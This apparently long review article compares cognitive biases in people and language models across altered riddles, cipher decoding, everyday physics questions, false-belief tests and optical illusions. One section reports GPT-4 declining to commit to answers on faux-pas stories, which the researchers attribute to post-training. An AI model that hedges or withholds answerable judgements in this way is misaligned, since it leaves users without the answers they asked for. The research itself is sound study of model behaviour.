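| GPT-4o | 3 / 84 / 92 | 59 / 71 / 94 | 84 / 88 / 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19 / 100 / 100 | 72 / 72 / 43 | 93 / 95 / 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34 / 98 / 30 | 95 / 100 / 70 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

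The language of the question made a large difference to the models' answers, but usually not the same difference it made to people's. On the "yes" or "no" question, Gemini followed the human pattern, doing well in Hebrew and badly in English and Russian. GPT-4o and Claude were almost always right in Russian, where people did worst. On the passport problem, people did best in Russian, which was GPT-4o's worst language.

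These results count against the simple idea that, in each language, a model inherits the mistakes of that language's speakers. They don't rule out inheritance, since a model trained on many languages can carry a habit from one to another. The questions also weren't equally hard in each language. In the text collections that Grander and colleagues used, "no" is about 13 times as common as "yes" in English and 15 times as common in Hebrew, while in Russian "yes" is about 1.25 times as common as "no". The models, unlike the people, were told to ignore any knowledge of well-known puzzles.

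### Is a human-like bias an inherited one?

*Anchors in the Machine* (2025) warns that similar behaviour is not enough to infer a shared process, and several of the human-like results above have plausible explanations other than inheritance.

Bini and colleagues suggest that models' preferences become more human-like partly because developers train them on people's ratings, and that their beliefs become more rational because larger models with more data are better at learning statistical facts. They did not test either idea. On the classic questions, models could also show a similar pattern by recalling textbooks, which explain the correct answer to a probability puzzle (a test of beliefs) but often report what most people choose between gambles (a test of preferences).

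One of their experiments shows that describing a human bias to a model can produce that bias. They gave models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people choose between gambles, and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by about 29%, and human-like ones rose by about 20%. This makes it more plausible that models learn biases from reading about them, although a summary in the prompt may affect a model differently from similar text in the training data.

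The forecasting mistake could be a convergent error. People and models both had to guess how a series behaves from about 40 noisy values, and both may have read too much into its recent course. Another of GPT-4's biases in Wang and Redelmeier's cases plausibly has a structural cause. GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when a case opened with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time when the same case opened with the patient's history of lung disease. The causal mask may be responsible, as with other order effects.

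The case for inheritance is stronger when models judge character from faces, because these judgements have little basis in reality and a model would gain nothing by discovering them independently. Lehr and colleagues think models most likely learned them from descriptions of people by writers who were themselves influenced by faces. They can't rule out that the training data contained other faces labelled with character traits. The error would be inherited from people either way, but only an experiment on training could confirm this.

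### Why amplification takes more than copying

A model that gave each answer as often as people do would be just as biased as people are. If 63% of people chose the more competent-looking face, such a model would choose it 63% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 88% of the time, so something must have strengthened the bias.

The simplest possible explanation is that a model's answers are more consistent than people's. People disagree with one another, but a model that always gave the majority's answer would choose the same face every time, even if everything it had learned about faces came from people. The bias would then be inherited, but its strength would come from how the model turns a range of human opinions into one answer. The ratings on the nine-point scale fit this explanation, since the designed features accounted for 81% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings and less than 4% of the variation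 in people's. The same could be true of the surgery case, where one model generated the answers for all 500 imaginary clinicians, and those answers may have varied much less than the answers of 500 real doctors would.

Consistency doesn't explain everything, however. People often rated the most extreme faces as less competent than more moderate ones, while GPT-4o rated the extreme faces highest. A model that followed the majority would have rated them lower too. GPT-4o seems to have learned a simpler rule than people use, roughly that more of the relevant features always means more competence. Some newer models are less rigid about this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, chose the expected face slightly less often when the two faces differed most than when they differed moderately.

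Lehr and colleagues also suggest that people may hide their true impressions out of politeness. If so, the human figure is too low, and the models might not be amplifying anything. GPT-4o is willing to say which of two strangers is more likely to be a serial killer, which many people would refuse to do. This fits the suggestion, but there is no direct evidence for it.

For moral choices, part of the explanation may be a second bias, the models' preference for "no". The people in Cheung and colleagues' study did not show this preference, so it cannot be an exaggeration of a human tendency measured there. When "no" also means doing nothing, the preference adds to any omission bias and makes it look stronger. Later training is another possible source, since Itzhak and colleagues found that it can greatly strengthen a bias that was barely visible before.

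## What happens when a familiar problem is changed by a few words?

Many classic bias tests use puzzles that appear with their answers in models' training data. To test whether a model is solving a puzzle or recalling its answer, researchers change a few words so that the old answer no longer fits. Two 2026 studies made such changes, and their results seem to conflict. The changes misled models far more than people in Fascendini and colleagues' study of riddles, but misled both in Studdiford and Lupyan's study of everyday questions.

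### Riddles without the trick

In the version of the cowboy riddle used in the test, the cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday instead of Friday, so the horse's name is no longer needed to explain the timing. Other altered riddles are even simpler. One asks how many bananas you can eat if your stomach is completely full. Another asks what speaks with a mouth, hears with ears, has a body and feels the wind. The answer is a person, while the answer to the original riddle, which describes something with no mouth, ears or body, is an echo.

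Each of the nine models answered all 60 riddles ten times, and each of the 100 people answered six. Models were right on 84.9% of the original riddles and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people were right on 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from interpreting the riddle as if it still had a trick. The models adjusted somewhat to the change, giving trick interpretations 83% of the time on originals and half the time on altered riddles.

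These scores come from a lenient answer key, which counts any answer that makes logical sense as correct. For the altered cowboy riddle, that includes the odd but consistent answer that the horse is called Sunday and the cowboy left on a Monday. The models' 50.7% is therefore a generous score. Under a stricter key, all nine models still did much worse on the altered riddles.

To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the original riddles and asked it to continue them word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The researchers then compared how well a model remembered a riddle with how well it answered both versions, adjusting for riddle difficulty and model ability. An increase of one standard deviation in recall raised the odds of a right answer to the original by 43% and lowered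 the odds for the altered version by 24%. Models that retrieve answers would be expected to show this pattern, because the same memory helps with the original and hurts with the altered version.

Memorizing a riddle doesn't make the mistake inevitable, however. Claude Opus 4.6 answered only 35% of the altered riddles correctly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had memorized just as many of the originals, answered 86% correctly. Something else must determine whether a model detects that the memorized answer no longer fits, and the study doesn't identify it.

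The comparison with people is also limited, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few answers from people who already knew a riddle. The remaining participants had almost no memorised answers to give by mistake. People who had memorised the originals might also have looked for a trick that was no longer there. The study shows that changed versions of familiar riddles mislead models, and that they rarely mislead people who don't know the originals.

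Similar failures occur with altered false-belief stories and with images that only resemble optical illusions.

### Why a likely answer can beat the right one

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, had predicted failures of this type from the way models learn. They reasoned from the problem that language models are mostly trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. A model should therefore do better when the task is common and when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks with a single correct answer, where likelihood ought to be irrelevant.

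Researchers tested GPT-4 on simple ciphers, which are decoded by moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12, although neither is harder to decode. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English and begins with the right letter, but otherwise has little to do with the message.

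GPT-4 also decoded messages more accurately when the answer was a likely sentence (51% correct) than when it was an unlikely string of words (13%). Its results in arithmetic showed a similar contrast. GPT-4 gave the right answer, 622.4, when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It gave 457.6 instead of 490.2 when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31.

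An altered riddle is hard for a model because it is a rare task that closely resembles a common one, and because the memorised answer is a very likely continuation of the text. The training objective contributes to the failure by rewarding likely text. The failure still counts as a training-data artefact, because a model trained on the same objective with as many altered riddles as originals should be much less likely to give the memorised answer.

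### Does reasoning first solve the problem?

Unlike the riddle study, some tests have included models that reason before answering. They found smaller effects, though the effects did not disappear.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It was almost perfect on some rare tasks, correctly forming acronyms from the second letter of each word 99.9% of the time. On the ciphers, its accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning when the answer was unlikely. On the rare version of the acronym task, it used far more reasoning than on the common one, though its accuracy was nearly the same on both.

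Google DeepMind researchers Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) applied the method to logic puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, editing 97 well-known puzzles slightly to make each answer obvious. One puzzle begins with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. The question is whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because each meeting either leaves the difference between two colours' numbers unchanged or changes it by three. To end with one colour, the other two must both reach zero, so their numbers must start equal or differ by a multiple of three, and here no two do. The easy version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and both turn maroon, leaving every chameleon maroon.

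OpenAI's o3, a later reasoning model, solved 87.6% of the original puzzles but only 74.2% of the easy versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 gave the right answer but used the method of the original proof and did not mention the simple pairing.

Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles in a new setting. The chameleons became football fans, and when supporters of two different teams meet, both switch to a third team. If models couldn't do the reasoning, the new setting shouldn't have helped. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

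| | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models in this comparison did better in the new setting, which suggests that the familiar wording was part of the problem. However, o3 solved only about three more puzzles. Language models wrote the first drafts of the new versions, which may have made the wording easier for models to follow.

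*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did worse on altered puzzles than on the originals. o3 solved 60% of 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, and GPT-4o solved 30%. o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, and GPT-4o solved three that o3 missed. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Some of the puzzles are also questionable. In one, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting any fur wet. The heat rules out the usual answer, a frozen river, and the intended answer is apparently that the dog is bald. A solver who misses this new trick may still have noticed that the old answer no longer works.

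The most recent of these tests, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026), covered eight pairs of models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. It used famous probability paradoxes and disguised versions that changed the story but kept the mathematics. Models were nearly perfect on most of the famous versions, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised ones. The models without reasoning did worst. Some of the stronger models still identified the original puzzle, so the true effect of losing the familiar wording may be larger.

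One of their puzzles reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant who wants the car picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers a switch. Switching wins two times in three. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host can't tell the sheep apart. He opens one of the other doors that hides a sheep, choosing at random if both do, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

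- If the contestant first picked the valuable sheep (probability 1/3), the host had to reveal the ordinary one.
- If the contestant first picked the car (1/3), the host would reveal the ordinary sheep only half the time, giving 1/6.
- The contestant can't have picked the ordinary sheep, because it is behind the open door.

The chance that the first pick was right is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so the contestant should stay. Several models still answered "switch". Many people who know the original problem would probably make the same mistake, but Avena and colleagues tested only models.

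### Everyday scenes that mislead people too

Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 short questions about everyday events, each with two possible answers. Changing one word often changed the correct answer, and people and models tended to miss the change on the same types of question. Asked what happens to soup on the stove when someone turns the stove on, 85% of people correctly said it gets warmer. When the soup was on the table instead, only 31% chose "colder", the answer in the key. Everyone knew that a wagon moves if someone pushes it from behind, but only 25% said it stays still if the person pushing is sitting in it.

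The researchers sorted the questions into 22 groups, based on 11 categories and whether the question asked about the cause or the outcome of an event. Across these groups, people's accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with the answers of gemma-4-12b, the model that matched them best. People and the model tended to find the same types of question hard, but the match on individual questions was only moderate. Overall, the model was right 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people.

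People's mistakes were moderately consistent, with a correlation of 0.60 between first and second scores in the retest of 70 other people.

The most accurate models avoided many human mistakes and so resembled people less, but one of them, DeepSeek-R1, still wrote longer reasoning for questions that people found harder. The same content may make a question difficult for both people and the model, even when the model answers correctly.

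### Is the answer key right?

The soup on the table gets colder only if it starts hot and the stove is too far away to warm it. The question includes neither detail. Soup from the fridge would get warmer, and soup at room temperature would stay the same, but people could choose only "warmer" or "colder". Readers also tend to assume a story mentions things for a reason. Someone who reads that Ali turned on the stove may reasonably suppose Ali is about to heat the soup.

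When the question gave the outcome and asked for the cause, people did much better. Told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, 95% said the soup must have been on the table, not the stove. This could mean that people have the relevant knowledge but don't always use it. But the reversed question is also clearer, because it tells the reader that the soup cooled.

In another, even more doubtful item, someone bumps a table with a glass on it. The answer marked correct is that the glass breaks, but most glasses would survive. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their questions are somewhat ambiguous, which is why they asked people for the more likely of two answers.

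Other items have only one defensible answer. For example, a painting north of Ali is still north of Ali after Ali turns around. Yet people were right on only 58% of compass questions about nearby objects such as paintings and 64% of those about distant places such as cities, where guessing would get 50%. So the shared errors can't all come from a faulty answer key.

The content of a question also matters when the answer key is debatable. In a further set of questions, Studdiford and Lupyan kept the story of the stove and changed only what was on the table. For coffee, 79% of people chose "colder", but fewer than 1% did for stew. People may picture the coffee as already poured and the stew as still cooking. That would be a sensible use of everyday knowledge and might not be an error, but the results show that people's answers depend on more than the stated facts. The models' answers also varied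 with the food or drink, and gemma-4-12b was more sensitive to these changes than people were.

### What happens inside the models

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the parts of the models that produce humanlike answers. They studied attention heads, which they call neurons. Attention heads are the separate units within each layer that pass information between tokens. The experiment had three steps.

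1. They wrote two kinds of variant for each question. One changed the relation and therefore the answer, for example from "north of" to "south of". The other changed only the content, for example from a painting to a mountain, which leaves the answer the same.
2. They ran the model on a variant, recorded the activity of one head, and inserted it while the model processed the original question. If this shifted the model's preference between the two answers more for changes of content than for changes of relation, they classed the head as content-sensitive. If the reverse was true, they classed it as abstraction-sensitive.
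3. They switched off growing numbers of heads of each type by setting their output to zero, and measured how well the model's answers still matched people's.

Switching off the attention heads that responded to content quickly weakened the models' match with people, but switching off those that responded to abstract relations did less harm than switching off heads at random. This pattern held across the 15 models tested this way, so their resemblance to people depended mainly on the heads that responded to content.

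Some of this effect could come from general damage to the models. Across the 15 models, switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than the alternatives did. These heads tended to be in earlier layers, so switching them off disturbs everything later layers compute. A stronger control would be to switch off random heads from the same layers.

The title of the paper, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, refers to mechanisms that people and models share. The intervention is direct evidence only about the mechanism in models, because nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person. People's answers also depend heavily on content, which makes a similar mechanism in people plausible, but quite different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour.

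### How both results can hold

The two studies changed different kinds of familiar material. The riddles are fixed texts with fixed answers. They appeared many times in the models' training data, but most of the participants were apparently not familiar with them. Only someone who remembers the horse can give that answer out of habit. Studdiford and Lupyan's questions were new, so there was no answer to remember. They depend on regularities that anyone learns from everyday life or from reading about it: stoves heat food, pushed wagons move, and things in front of you are behind you once you turn around. The questions describe cases in which these usually reliable regularities fail.

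The two failures therefore probably have different causes. Giving the old answer to an altered riddle is a training-data artefact. Expecting the soup to get warmer, where that is a mistake at all, could be a convergent error, because people and models both benefit from learning what stoves do. It could also be inherited, since models learn about stoves from text by people who make the same assumption. The study doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

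If this explanation is right, people who have memorised the original riddles should make the models' mistake on the altered ones, and models should not make it on riddles they have never read. The puzzles that Malek and colleagues moved to a new setting support the second prediction, but nobody in these studies tested the first.

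## Do people and models fail the same false-belief tests?

A false-belief test measures whether a person or model can predict what someone who is wrong about the facts will think or do. Psychologists have given such tests to children since the 1980s, so the stories used in them are very likely in models' training data, as the riddles were. False-belief tests are among the standard tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what other people believe, want and feel.

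In the *unexpected-transfer* task, Sally leaves her sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne puts it under the couch. The child must say where Sally will look when she comes back. In the *unexpected-contents* task, the child learns that a bag labelled "chocolate" really holds popcorn, and must say what a newcomer who can't see inside will think it holds. Sobel (2023), in *Growing out of your own mind*, notes that the second task also tests whether children can track how their own belief about the container has changed.

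A child who answers "on the table" has set aside what they know about the couch and answered based on what Sally believes. Psychologists therefore take a right answer as evidence that the child understands that other people can have false beliefs. But the test also measures whether the child can follow the story and remember both places. A control version, in which Anne moves a different object, helps to identify children who just name the last place they heard.

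### A bag that anyone can see into

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave both types of task to 11 models in work first released in 2023. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. Kosinski concluded that either models had developed theory of mind without being trained for it, or the tests had never measured it.

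Tomer Ullman responded in 2023 by making the container transparent. The newcomer can now see the popcorn, so the misleading label should no longer matter, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the newcomer believed the label. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) reports that another team later found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 right on only 18.8% of transparent-container items. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the models kept giving the answer that fits the original story rather than choosing at random.

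That looks like the failure on altered riddles, but it could have other causes. Keller and Eisenmann point out that models learn about the world only through language and have never seen a transparent bag. Pi and colleagues tested several explanations with a method called SCALPEL, which spells out one inference at a time to find the step a model misses.

In one story, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The model has to complete the sentence "She loves eating ..." with "ice cream" or "jam". If the container is opaque, the answer is jam, because Anna must be pleased about what she thinks is inside. If it is transparent, the intended answer is ice cream. The researchers wrote several versions of 14 such stories and ran each version 20 times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last two versions were follow-up controls, run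 after the original GPT-3.5 was no longer available.

| What the story states | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22 | 20 |
| The container is see-through | 19 | 20 |
| The container is transparent and anyone can see inside | 19 | 20 |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33 | 36 |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She reads, looks and recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |
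| She reads, looks and recognises what the label says | – | 27 |
| She reads, looks and visualises what is inside | – | 56 |

Explaining transparency made no difference, which suggests that the models weren't failing just because they didn't know what a transparent container is. Mentioning that Anna looked at the container helped a little, but GPT-4 improved dramatically only when the story also mentioned that she recognised the contents. Adding a sentence can't explain this improvement by itself, because an almost identical sentence about recognising the label barely helped. Mentioning something happening in Anna's mind can't explain it either, because "visualises" helped much less than "recognises". Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was failing to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will know what it holds.

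In the version GPT-4 passed, however, the story says that Anna recognises the ice cream, so the model no longer has to infer what she believes, only to use that belief. The experiment therefore shows where GPT-4 needed help, but not why. A strong habit of following the label, learned from many standard stories, could also block the inference. The stories are also a little odd, because Anna reads the label and is delighted, and a reader might reasonably suppose that the label delighted her. Pi and colleagues did not test people, so nobody knows how many would have chosen "jam".

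### People fail some of the altered stories too

Ullman had assumed that small changes like these wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) checked this assumption with 757 people, who failed half of the altered versions.

The supplement to *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024) gives the details. In one story, Lucy puts a carton of juice in the cupboard and goes to school, and Mia moves it to the fridge. The researchers changed this story and two others in four ways, and each person answered one version of one story:

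- The containers are transparent, so Lucy can see the juice when she walks in.
- The juice is *on* the cupboard and then *on* the fridge, and Lucy looks around the kitchen when she returns.
- Mia texts Lucy that she is going to move the juice to the fridge, and Lucy believes her.
- The question is where Mia, who moved the juice, will look for it.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed the first three versions. People failed the first two, usually answering that Lucy would look where she had left the juice, and did better on the last two. Strachan and colleagues point out that the versions differ in timing. In the two that people failed, Lucy can discover the move only after she comes back. In the other two, everything that determines the character's belief has happened by the time the character comes back.

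The answers that people and models give to the first two versions may not be mistakes. The story ends with a mention that Lucy doesn't know what happened while she was away, followed by the question of where she will look when she comes home. It is sensible to answer that she will go to where she left the juice, even if she notices it elsewhere a moment later.

These results considerably weaken the claim that only models fail such tests, but they don't refute it. Hu and colleagues note that models still did significantly worse than people on the altered stories. The difference is clearest in the text-message story, where Lucy has been told where the juice will be and believes it, yet both GPT models answered that she would look in the old place. Ambiguity in the story can't easily explain this error, and people did better on it.

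Strachan and colleagues used only unexpected-transfer stories, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 18.8% on mislabelled transparent containers. Most adults might well find those items easy, but Ullman made a similar assumption about the transfer stories and was wrong. Studies in this field often lack human data. Only 17 (34.7%) of the studies covered by *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with people on the same task.

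### When caution counts as a wrong answer

Strachan and colleagues added the altered stories to a larger comparison, which tested 1,907 people in all, 250 of them on a set of five tests of theory of mind. They ran each test 15 times on each of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. People and all three models scored almost perfectly on both the standard false-belief stories and newly written ones. The new stories kept the familiar plot, though, so these results can't rule out that the models relied on a learned pattern.

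GPT-4 matched or beat people on every test except the one on faux pas. In one story from that test, Lisa visits her friend Jill, who has just put up new curtains. Lisa calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. On this test, GPT-4 scored well below people, GPT-3.5 got nearly everything wrong, and Llama 2 was almost always right.

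The GPT models recognised that Jill would feel hurt. When asked whether Lisa knew about the curtains, they almost never said that she did, and usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations: the models couldn't infer what Lisa knew, they could think of the right answer but not judge it more likely than the alternatives, or they could do both but wouldn't commit to an answer. To test these, the researchers asked whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then got every question right, which fits only the third explanation.

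There was a catch, because "didn't know" was the right answer every time. A model that always assumed ignorance would also have got full marks. The researchers therefore wrote six new stories, each with three endings, and gave them to the models and to 900 more people. In one, Michael was an awkward boy who wrote poetry at school. At a reunion, his former classmate Amanda makes one of three remarks:

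- She hopes that the awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't coming, which suggests that she hasn't recognised Michael.
- She asks where the bar is, which is no evidence either way.
- She asks whether he still writes poetry, which suggests that she knows who he is.

Both people and the two GPT models changed their answers with the remark. Llama 2 didn't distinguish between the question about the bar and the one about poetry. Its near-perfect score on the original test probably came from a tendency to assume ignorance. GPT-4 was also much more likely than people to answer that it couldn't tell. After the neutral remark, it did so in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people.

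Declining to answer is not obviously a mistake. In the peer reviews published with *Testing Theory of Mind in Large Language Models and Humans* (2024), one referee shared the doubts in GPT-4's answer about another story, in which a man tells his hosts that he dislikes apple pie. Only 78% of people gave the expected answer to that story, compared with 92% for the curtains story.

Strachan and colleagues attribute the faux pas result to a gap between what models can do and what they do when tested, and suspect that this gap comes from training meant to stop models from making things up. If they are right, the failure comes from post-training and not from human errors in the training text. But they didn't compare models before and after that training, so this explanation remains a plausible guess.

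### How much can a model learn from text alone?

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used 41 models whose weights anyone can download, because post-training and undisclosed training data make commercial models a poor guide to what can be learned from language alone. They compared the models with 613 people from an earlier experiment, using passages written for that experiment instead of published ones.

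In a typical passage, John puts a book in a box, and someone else moves it to a basket while John is either watching or away. The passage then breaks off at "John thinks the book is in the ..." or "John looks for the book in the ...". There were 12 such scenarios, each with 16 versions that varied John's presence, the final sentence, which place was mentioned first and which was mentioned last. This gave 192 passages in total.

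Each person completed one passage. For the models, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

log odds = log P(box) − log P(basket)

A positive value means the model favours the box, where John left the book. This is right if John was away when the book was moved and wrong if he saw the move. The models did not have to follow instructions or explain their answers, so the method measures something close to what they learned from predicting text.

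John's presence reliably shifted the odds in 14 of the 41 models (34%), always in the right direction. People were right on 82.7% of passages, the best models on 74.5%, and the average model on 56.4%. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction training made a clear difference once size was taken into account.

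Trott and colleagues then tested whether the patterns a model learns from text could account for people's answers. If they could, then once a model's log odds for a passage were known, knowing whether John saw the move would not improve predictions of how people complete it. But it improved them a great deal for all 41 models. Whether John saw the move also changed people's answers much more than any model's.

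Both people and models were more likely to choose the box when the final sentence used "John thinks" rather than "John looks for", whether or not John had seen the move. This time, the effect was larger in people than in about half of the models and smaller than in the rest.

A simple explanation is that people often write "John thinks" when John may be wrong, since otherwise they could just state the fact. A system that learns which words go together can therefore learn to associate "thinks" with false beliefs. Working out what John knows is harder, because no single word signals it. The reader has to keep track of where the book is, who was in the room and what each person saw.

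When John did see the move, this association leads people and models to make the same mistake. Models may have inherited it from human writing. It could also be a convergent error, if people and models both learn the association from how others use the word. Trott and colleagues show that text is enough to produce an effect of this size, but this doesn't prove that people get it from text.

The other half of their conclusion is less secure. These models did not learn enough from text to match people's sensitivity to what John knows, but larger ones might. None of the 41 models tested was a leading commercial model, and GPT-4 had already scored almost perfectly on Strachan and colleagues' standard stories. But success by such a model would be weaker evidence of what can be learned from text alone, because its developers don't disclose everything that went into it.

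### Newer models

The standard stories are now too easy to distinguish the best models. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on questions from 46 theory-of-mind tasks. On the tasks covered by earlier benchmarks, average accuracy was between 90% and 100% on most questions. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that models have also improved greatly on altered stories since 2023. It attributes most of the gain to generally more capable models and part of it to reasoning before answering.

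Some of the improvement may come from newer models having learned the answers to Ullman's altered stories, which have been public since 2023. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a test. A model can learn the right answer about the transparent bag without getting better at working out what people can see.

Models still do poorly on questions about what other people can see or otherwise perceive. In Tong and colleagues' test, the median accuracy on these questions was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models had to answer without reasoning first. Trained annotators supplied the correct answers, so there is no score for ordinary people taking the same test.

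Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested both people and models on a task that is harder to pass by recalling a story. Participants have to create beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, rather than answer questions. For example, to make Liam believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it isn't, a participant can let him see it there, send him out and then move it. Forty people and six models attempted 600 such tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% and was the only model to do better than people, though its success varied more from one setting to another, such as from a hospital to a hotel.

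Both people and models did worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. This difficulty probably arose independently in each, because the task itself requires more for a false belief. For a true belief, the character only has to see how things are, while for a false one the participant must also hide a change from the character. The people's scores are probably a little higher than the general population's would be, since the researchers admitted only those who had first passed two simple tasks.

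GPT-5 can also be wrong about how people do on these tests. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a story in which Alice puts her violin in a blue container, one of four in a row, and goes out. Her sister moves the violin to the red container and rearranges the row so that the red container stands where the blue one was. The question is how likely Alice is to look in each container. Psychologists use this design because knowing where the violin is can influence adults' estimates.

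People gave the blue container 59% to 71%. When the researchers asked GPT-5 to predict people's answers, it predicted 80% to 85%. In about half of its written reasoning, it cited research in which 80% to 90% of people choose the original container, but that research typically used only two containers. GPT-5 applied a finding about the familiar version of the test to a different version, which is a training-data artefact much like those in the riddles.

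### What do these tests measure?

Hu and colleagues think that researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they define it differently. Some mean that a model gives the same answers as people, while others mean that it reaches those answers by the same kind of computation. Researchers who find theory of mind in models have mostly shown matching answers, and those who deny it have mostly used altered stories to argue that the computation differs. Both groups can be right, because a model could give the same answers as people through a different computation.

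Hu and colleagues compare false-belief tests to tests of multiplication. A program could look up products in a stored table, and someone could add the missing entry each time it failed. Its score would rise without the program learning to multiply. They would rather know how a model gets its answers, and they warn that a score can overstate or understate the model's ability.

A model can pass a false-belief test without reasoning about beliefs. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model might predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually kept there. The transparent bag test requires some knowledge of physics as well as of minds, so a model could fail it even if it can reason about beliefs. A child who didn't know the word "transparent" might fail for that reason alone. Wording can also affect the answer, as it did in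 the question about the soup. If a story specifies that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, readers may conclude that Sam has to rely on the label.

This criticism applies to Ullman's own alterations, and Ullman is one of the three who make it. The three recommend listing the other skills each test requires, adding control items for those skills, and testing people instead of assuming they will get everything right.

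Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined the internal computations of two Llama models and one Qwen model. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The researchers propose that the model marks each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. To answer the question, it uses the marks for the character and the container to find the mark for the right drink, then uses that mark to retrieve the drink's name.

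To test this, they ran one of the Llama models on a story whose answer was the second drink, coffee. They then replaced part of its internal activity with activity from a different story, whose answer was the first drink, tea. When they replaced activity in the middle layers, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. When they replaced it in later layers, the model answered "tea". The middle layers evidently carried a reference to whichever drink came first, while the later layers carried the drink's name.

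This is strong evidence that the models solved these stories by a systematic method rather than loose word association. Nobody knows whether people do anything similar. The experiments used only stories that the models had answered correctly, and those stories stated outright when one character could see what the other was doing. In Pi and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 had to infer from a transparent container that Anna could see the ice cream, and it failed.

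## Do models see optical illusions or recognise the pictures?

Famous optical illusions raise the same doubt as famous false-belief stories. They appear all over the web with explanations, so a model can give the answer people give even if its vision is nothing like theirs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but one ends in ordinary arrowheads and the other in arrowheads turned back to front, so that their fins open outwards. To most people, the line with the open fins looks longer. A vision-language model could pick the same line by any of three routes:

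- The fins mislead the image processing itself, so the network's internal estimate of one line's length is too high.
- The model recognises a famous figure and gives the answer that goes with it, whatever this particular drawing shows. The answer may even be "they are equal", since every explanation of the illusion includes that fact.
- The model repeats how people describe such figures. It registers correctly which line has the open fins, then applies the rule that this line looks longer.

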